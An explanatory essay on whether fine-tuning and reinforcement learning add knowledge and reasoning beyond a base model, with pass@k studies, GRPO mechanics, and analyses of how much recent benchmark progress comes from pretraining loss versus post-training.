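Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, since after 50 passes the model had learned all the unknown ones it trained on. But it then got nearly half of the well-known facts in the test wrong. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

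accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

*k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the score to 36.4%.

Stopping fine-tuning early or removing the unknown facts beforehand avoids most of the damage, but neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn those facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several methods of matching fine-tuning data to what the base model already knows.

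*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the errors to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place labelled "Loc_fcfb42" caused no such errors, even when the model learned many new facts of this kind. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes similar evidence from earlier work, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The 2026 paper proposes self-distillation, in which the model's own predictions help guide its training. A model trained this way learned new facts with fewer errors about old ones, so the conflict that Gekhman and colleagues found seems to depend partly on the training method.

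A model also has to be able to use a new fact. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its training cutoff, then asked questions that required combining an event with other knowledge, such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023?" Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy they had first fine-tuned to reason in steps, it rose from 27% to 55%. That copy reached 71% with the event in its prompt. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the main differences are much larger.

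### Continued pretraining

If a few thousand examples can't supply much knowledge, a developer can instead use continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training of a finished base model on a large body of new text. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hugging Face's leaderboard lists continually pretrained models as a separate type from pretrained and fine-tuned ones.

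The method needs scale. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a small version, with three passes over their 100 news events as plain text, and the base model answered only 16% of the combined questions. Three passes are very few, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training on billions of tokens.

No sharp boundary separates continued pretraining from fine-tuning. Both usually adjust the parameters to make the next token in the training text more probable. In fine-tuning, developers often count only the errors in the response and typically use less data, but the amount of data no longer reliably distinguishes the two. The final round of fine-tuning for the K2-Horizon flagship used 330 billion tokens, 2,200 times as many as the largest dataset in the imitation study and more than DeepMind used to pretrain Gopher.

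If researchers call any training run large enough to add knowledge "pretraining", the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining is true by definition and can't guide a developer's choice. Researchers can test the claim only for a stated amount and kind of data. LIMA tested it with less than a million tokens, and Gudibande and colleagues used up to 150 million. In 2023, they thought it was unclear whether anyone could collect imitation data on a scale close to pretraining, but the K2 Team has since done so with 10 trillion tokens of model-written text.

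## Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

Fine-tuning on examples can show a model answers it would never have written itself, but reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions the model produces. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining and only makes rare good answers common. Others report that, after reinforcement learning, some models solve problems their starting models failed hundreds of times.

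### Learning from scored attempts

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A correct answer has a larger advantage, and so a stronger effect on the parameters, when correct answers are rare. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the other 15 has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −1.

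If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove. A group with only correct answers contributes nothing either. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* independent answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

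1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ

If *p* is the chance that a single answer is correct, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is almost 100% when *p* is 50%, 28% when *p* is 2%, and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%. The model can still learn to solve a problem it rarely or never gets right if practice on other problems improves a skill that this one needs.

### Solving a problem at least once

To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly *k* answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate for each problem

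pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.5. The score for a test is the average pass@*k* over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probability 0.5 and 0.02, and the trained model with probability 0.95 and 0.

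| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks each question once. With four or more attempts, the base model is more likely to produce at least one correct answer. But a lower pass@256 doesn't prove that the trained model has lost an ability. If it solved the second problem once in a thousand attempts instead of never, its pass@256 would be 0.61, still far below the base model's.

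### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other open projects had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested models trained on programming and on mathematics problems with images. For the hardest tests, they sampled 1,024 answers per problem.

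The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics test Minerva, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

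Yue and colleagues also measured how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about the same as for the answers the base model was most likely to generate itself. They concluded that the base model was already capable of the trained model's ways of reasoning. But they checked only two AIME problems, and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it could miss a few improbable but decisive steps.

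Even if the base model's coverage is a limit, current training is far below it by their own figures. On 821 held-out competition problems, the Qwen2.5 7B base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). After training with each of six algorithms, its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) was between 24% and 28%. That accuracy could more than double before it reached the base model's pass@256.

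### Luck, short runs and narrow training

A model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of 64%. Base models vary their answers more than models trained with reinforcement learning, so they are more likely to reach the right one by luck.

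Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems a model had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four. The curves also crossed on programming tests, where a guess almost never passes all the automatic checks. Lucky guesses may therefore inflate the base models' lead in mathematics, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

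Concerns about the length and breadth of training are harder to dismiss. The model trained on only 2,000 problems in the experiment that followed one GRPO run over time.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

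Each step used 128 problems, so 450 steps are about 29 passes through the collection. After step 150, accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others, a clear sign of overfitting. Most of the coverage also disappeared during this period. With three of the six algorithms compared, pass@256 on the held-out problems was at or slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

However, more varied training data doesn't remove the effect. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The run made only about two passes through the problems but produced 1.6 million answers to learn from. The most common outcome, especially on mathematics tests, was again a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024.

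### What counts as a new solution

If reinforcement learning only made a model give its most likely answers more often, a different sampling method should do the same without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and so favours answers that were already likely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, power sampling added 2 to 4 points for three models, while reinforcement learning added 13. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. This may be partly due to the sampler itself, which nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended without a final answer.

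They then let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own solutions to 120 AIME problems but replaced its next token whenever its top choice differed from the trained model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens.

| Who chooses the tokens | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with about 4% from the trained model | 18.4% |
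| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model can evidently carry out nearly all of a solution and lacks only a few decisions. A third of the gain comes from an opening word that the trained model always uses. This fits the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing skill, but the base model's own first choice at the same points recovered much less of the gain. The mixed version also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some of the trained model's lost coverage therefore seems to come from a loss of variety that higher accuracy did not require.

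Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies directly. They took 16 answers from the Qwen3-14B base model and 16 from its trained version on each of 240 questions, and had a language model group them by method. The trained model used an average of 2.7 methods per question, compared with the base model's 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to prove a method is new, because a method the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 44% of the time.

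The same caution applies to a rise in pass@k. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow coverage by changing how often the language model uses strategies it already has.

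When a solution is rare enough, it stops being useful to distinguish it from a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds solutions the base model lacked by improving sub-steps it could already solve. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would solve the whole problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice nobody would have obtained the complete solution from it.

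### Where training extended a model's reach

In their 2025 project ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues made an early claim that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). They used several techniques, including periodic resets, to keep the long run stable. They reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities and rivalled the scores of larger models on some tests.

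According to Cheng and colleagues, coverage grows mostly where it started low, both in ProRL and in their own results. Their clearest case is BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The choice of training problems also mattered. On the programming test CodeContests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data reversed the direction in which coverage moved.

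#### A little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues aimed their training at the problems that give no reward signal. They ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem up to 256 times, to identify those just within or just beyond its ability. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the student model trained on them. The student then trained with ordinary GRPO on problems from a difficulty range chosen to include enough problems it could sometimes solve.

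Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

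The starting models would probably have solved some of the 226 problems in a second set of 256 attempts. A problem that a model solves 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of going unsolved in one set and a 54% chance of being solved in the next. Sampling the starting models again would show how many of the 226 they can solve. The average gain of 9.8 points doesn't have this flaw, because it also counts the problems that only the starting models solved.

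The starting scores raise a more serious doubt. In these tests, Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 15.2%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Scores this low suggest that many answers were cut off or ended in the wrong format, so training may have raised scores partly by fixing these problems rather than by teaching mathematics.

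The experiment also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Cai and colleagues didn't test the curriculum and the teacher's solutions separately. The result is still encouraging as a practical recipe, since a hundred or so worked solutions is a tiny fraction of what developers normally use for distillation.

#### Controlled pretraining

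Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

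On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On longer problems, it extended what the models could solve, raising pass@128 by as much as 42%. This happened when the models trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

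This result largely reconciles the two sides. School and competition mathematics are common in pretraining text, so they resemble the problems on which coverage had no room to grow, while BoxNet is closer to the longer problems. But the models are tiny and trained on only one kind of exercise, so the exact thresholds won't apply to models like Qwen3.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes two reasons a base model might never solve a problem. It may lack one of the skills involved, or it may have them all but fail to combine them. Qu cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. In Qu's own tests on three small models, reinforcement learning did not improve models that had mastered the separate skills but never sampled a complete solution. After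 a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

### How the base model affects the size of the gain

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much pretraining exposure reinforcement learning needs to carry a skill over to a new setting. They wrote the same arithmetic into a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often simple two-operation problems from that setting appeared in pretraining. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then used the new setting. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when the setting made up zero or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

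Better pretraining in general helps too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

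Pass@16, however, hardly changed during reinforcement learning in the larger chess models, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it further. On hard puzzles, some correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen became likely after reinforcement learning, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The best share of compute to give reinforcement learning for pass@1 rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A developer with a large budget therefore has reason to use compute for both stages.

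#### Qwen and Llama under the same training

The same recipe often produces unequal results across model families. When Cai and colleagues applied plain reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 49.8% to 66.4% on MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose only from 9.2% to 12.4%. Qwen's pass@256 stayed at about 95%, and Llama's fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The reward mechanism can explain some of this. A model that solves few problems produces many groups with no correct answer, so it learns from fewer groups. Habits acquired in pretraining may also matter. Qu describes work by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models improve more under reinforcement learning if they already tend to check their results, back up after a mistake and set intermediate goals. Models that lacked these habits gained much more from reinforcement learning after continued pretraining on text rich in them.

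A model's family is a poor predictor of the outcome, though. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used one recipe on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, and all three gained about 13 points on MATH-500. The Llama model started lower, at 46%, and finished at 59%, while the Qwen models finished at 84% and 89%. Differences also appear between models outside the Llama family. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B the same mathematics problems, coverage on AIME 2025 grew for one model and shrank for the other.

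#### Fitted upper limits

With enough reinforcement learning, a model's accuracy should approach some limit. Khatri and colleagues estimated it by fitting this curve to scores during training:

score = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R* is the starting score and *A* is the upper limit. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, about six times as many as ProRL used. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the limit at 64.5% of the held-out problems.

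Size raised the limit considerably. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts, surpassed the 8B model's performance using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Scout's pretraining also differed in other ways, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still what one would expect if the base model limits what later training can achieve.

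The limit also depends on the training recipe. Computing the final layer's output at higher numerical precision raised the fitted limit from 52% to 61% in one version of the 8B experiment, with no change to the base model. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised it. The margin of error, estimated from repeated runs, is about 2 points, so the gain from higher precision is far too large to be noise. A plateau under one recipe is therefore only a lower bound on the base model's ceiling, and developers who mistake it for the ceiling may pretrain a new model when they could have improved the existing one's training.

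Short runs can't show where the limit is. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to their first 200 steps, and both matched the data almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

The 100,000-hour run doesn't settle the dispute about coverage either. Khatri and colleagues tracked the average success rate over 16 attempts at each problem, which rises both when a model solves new problems and when it solves old ones more reliably. A much stronger test would compare pass@1024 at the start and end of a run that long, on problems the base model almost never solves. Most of the crossing curves come from runs of only a few hundred steps.

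## How much of recent progress comes from pretraining

A developer can release a better model by pretraining a better base or by getting more out of the base it already has. Reinforcement learning experiments show that the second way works, but they don't show how much of the rise in benchmark scores has come from it. To estimate that share, researchers need a measure of the base model that later training can't affect, and they usually choose pretraining loss.

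### Open models at a fixed loss

The most direct estimate for open models comes from the 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose base-model losses Ivanov measured. Ivanov fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an equation of this form:

ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The loss is the base model's and the date is the finished model's, so *c* is how many points per year scores rose among models whose bases predicted text equally well. The estimate was 6.9 points per year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Loss and date together explained 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

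Ivanov compared the rise in scores at a fixed loss, 6.9 points a year, with the rise of the open frontier, the line through the best open reasoning models over time. The frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast.

The published 95% interval for this share is 35% to 75%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the 6.9, which has a range of 4.8 to 9.0. Dividing those limits by the frontier trend of 13.3 gives 36% and 68%. The frontier trend is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. If the two errors are independent, combining them gives roughly 37% to 73%, close to the published range. Simple changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. Using only one developer's models changed it more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error every time.

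*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the framework behind the index, assumes no relationship between training compute and performance. The close fit between scores and pretraining is therefore a real finding about these models rather than a product of how the index is built, though there are only 19 of them.

### Why 52% is neither a cause nor a limit

The result attributes 52% of progress to release date and 48% to loss, but this is not a split between post-training and pretraining. Release date covers everything apart from loss that changed over those 18 months. That includes better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, stronger teachers for distillation and more practice for benchmarks, as well as improvements in pretraining that loss doesn't measure. For example, a developer who adds worked solutions to the pretraining text may get a base model that learns to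 reason more easily, even if it predicts web pages no better than before.

Similarly, if a base model's loss on the chosen text is a noisy measure of its ability, the regression underestimates the effect of loss and attributes some of it to the date. The regression could also overestimate the effect of loss. Developers who can afford a strong base model can probably also afford more post-training, and the regression would then attribute the gains from both to the lower loss.

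The two numbers in the fraction also cover different models, since the 6.9 is an average over all 19 models and the 13.3 follows only the record holders. Their difference of 6.4 points a year is therefore not an estimate of what pretraining contributed. That estimate would require multiplying *b* by the yearly fall in loss among the frontier's base models, and the product and the 6.9 need not add up to 13.3.

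The 52% figure describes a period when developers were free to improve both stages, so it also doesn't limit what post-training could do alone. If developers stopped improving their base models, they could move people and computing power to post-training. Progress at a fixed loss might then speed up, or it might slow down if post-training could do little more to improve the existing base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over to closed models, especially if developers agreed to stop lowering their models' loss.

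In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) lean towards the first possibility. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system better than human AI researchers. This is a judgement by forecasters, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the regression.

### Models with nearly equal loss

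A simpler comparison uses the published loss figures of OpenAI and Anthropic, which each released several models with almost the same loss but very different scores. The table shows scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, as 机器之心 reports them. Only comparisons within a company are fair, because the companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings but OpenAI's at their public ones.

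| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's score rose 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss.

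These gains work out at about 24 and 16 points a year, or about 3.5 and 2.3 times the 6.9 that Ivanov found for open models. They are probably larger because both periods include a company's switch to reasoning models, whereas all 19 open models were already reasoning models. On Epoch AI's own index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. (Ivanov quotes a frontier trend of 16.6 from Epoch AI, so the rate depends on the version of the trend used.) Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of progress and names reasoning models as the cause.

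However, the 6 points a year do not measure pretraining alone, because models without long reasoning also benefit from better fine-tuning. Developers also have less reason to build these models on their best base models now that reasoning models score higher.

GPT-4.5 shows that lower loss does not guarantee a higher score. Its base model predicted OpenAI's code better than o3's did, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Its larger base still seems to have helped, because it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

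That conclusion doesn't extend to 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, 27 points more than o3, and its loss was 0.141 lower. One way to estimate how much of this gain came from pretraining is to use the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, when loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the later fall in loss should have raised the score by about 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain. So a given fall in loss doesn't always come with the same rise in score. Cotra and Denain likewise found no acceleration in the index to match the one in loss.

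Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6, so most of that gain must have come from something other than lower loss. Between two unreleased Anthropic models from August and November, the loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225 and the score rose from 175.8 to 186.3, so pretraining probably contributed more to that gain. Even within this one year, a lower loss didn't guarantee a higher score, since the unreleased August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less.

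Before Anthropic published these figures, outsiders had to guess at the cause of each advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability, quotes Anthropic as crediting human research but withholding the details. It lists more training compute as a likely factor and reports a suggestion that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining. That suggestion now looks sound, because Mythos Preview's loss was 0.250, well below the Sonnet models' 0.279. How much of the jump pretraining explains is still unknown.

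Equal loss also doesn't prove that two base models are equally good, because models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task, as the researcher Arkil Patel points out. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so o1's base could have been better than GPT-4o's at mathematics without a visible change in that loss. Open models offer at least one cleaner comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and gained 3.5 points over it on the Japanese financial exams through further post-training.

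### Longer answers and training in between

Some of the gain at equal loss comes from computation that users pay for with each answer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes an early comparison in which reinforcement learning improved the model directly and also enabled it to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. The longer reasoning raised the score much more than the direct improvement did. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much to generate.

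The two effects are hard to separate, because a model without this training gets less out of the extra tokens. The extra tokens may also not always be necessary, since developers can train a later model on the good answers that long reasoning produced. A fairer test would compare GPT-4o, o1 and o3 at several fixed token limits. The 19 open models had no such limit, so part of their gain of 6.9 points a year may come only from newer models writing more before answering.

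Mid-training is another possible source of recent progress, and a developer can count it as part of either pretraining or post-training. For the K2-Horizon flagship, later training added 16.6 points on GPQA Diamond if the base model is the checkpoint after the first mid-training stage, but 2.4 points if it is the checkpoint after the last mid-training stage.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have given some of the models in the table similar training without reporting it. Training on a few hundred billion tokens of mathematics could greatly improve a model's reasoning while hardly changing how well it predicts a company's private code. In the equal-loss comparisons, the gain would then appear as a gain from post-training, even though the training method was the same as in pretraining.

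### Pachocki and Kaplan

OpenAI's Pachocki interprets the same figures differently. In his view, the many techniques that developers apply to a trained model are "mostly harnessing" intelligence that came from learning to predict a very large body of text. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂(*p*) bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. GPT-4o's loss works out to about 1.30 bits per token and GPT-6.2 Astra's to about 1.10. If both models split OpenAI's test code into the same tokens, the newer model could store it in 16% less space.

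Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. According to 机器之心, he favours loss because it summarises broad ability in a single number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan replies that the measure leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

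His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse and lose little by it, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. For instance, they could change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, and the finished model might be just as good. Yano and colleagues' experiments support this. Their models trained with a constant learning rate did worse than the alternatives before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be as capable as any other model, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives tokens containing Z a probability of zero.

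Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. They might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The loss measured before that stage would then not reflect some of the learning that Pachocki considers most important.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more about what to limit than about how models learn. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside the ECI and other tests. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal.

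The scores of GPT-4o and o3 are compatible with both positions. Reinforcement learning may have added most of the 22 points by making reliable use of what the base model had already learned, as "harnessing" implies. Testing Pachocki's view would require knowing how far post-training can improve an unchanged base model before it stops helping. The equal-loss comparisons show only how far OpenAI had got by April 2025, and the pass@k experiments mostly used much smaller models.

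### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no single correct share for pretraining. OpenAI's figures fill three cells of a two-by-two grid of pretraining and later training, if o3's base was about as good as GPT-4o's and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o only in its base. The fourth cell is a hypothetical model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's later training, and its score here, 167, is invented.

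| | Base like GPT-4o's | Base like GPT-4.5's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 127 | 137 |
| o3's reasoning training | 149 | 167 (invented) |

Going from the top left cell to the bottom right adds 40 points. Pretraining's share of that gain depends on which step comes first, even though the models and scores are the same either way. If the developer improves the base first, the new base adds 10 points and reasoning training adds 30, so pretraining's share is 25%. If reasoning training comes first, it adds 22 points and the new base adds 18, so pretraining's share is 45%.

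The shares differ because the better base makes reasoning training more effective. The better base alone adds 10 points and reasoning training alone adds 22, but the two together add 8 more than the sum. Averaging the two orders, a common method, gives pretraining 35%. This splits the 8 points equally, which is only a convention. If the fourth model had scored 159, the effects would add up exactly, and pretraining's share would be 31% in either order.

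Ivanov assumes this simpler case. The equation has a term for loss and a term for date but none for their combination, so it adds the same 6.9 points for a year of post-training progress whether the base model is weak or strong. If stronger bases gain more, 6.9 is an average that depends on which 19 models were available.

A developer can decide what to do next without knowing the shares. One who has the GPT-4o model in the grid should compare the 22 points from reasoning training with the 10 from a new base, and the cost of each. One who already has o3 is choosing between 18 points from a new base and whatever further post-training would add.

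### One recipe on several bases

Researchers can test whether better base models gain more from post-training by applying the same post-training to several of them. Two studies did this with reinforcement learning and tested the results on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the first two models below, and Cai and colleagues the other two. The last column gives the factor by which training multiplied the odds of a right answer.

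| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 59% | 13 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76% | 89% | 13 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.2% | 12.4% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8% | 66.4% | 16.6 | 2.0 |

In the first pair, whether the better base gained more depends on the unit. Both models gained 13 points, but training removed more than half of the Qwen model's errors and only a quarter of the Llama model's, so the better base gained considerably more in odds. The ECI has the same problem, because its designers also had to choose a scale. A different scale could change Ivanov's 52% even if the models stayed the same.

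In the second pair, the model that started higher gained more on both measures. But their developers had already post-trained both models, and the Llama model's very low scores may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Qwen and Llama also differ in their training text, their reasoning habits and their preparation for tests, so neither pair isolates the quality of pretraining.

In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from reinforcement learning. These experiments come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining because the rest of the method stayed the same. They are the best evidence that the two stages reinforce each other, although the largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

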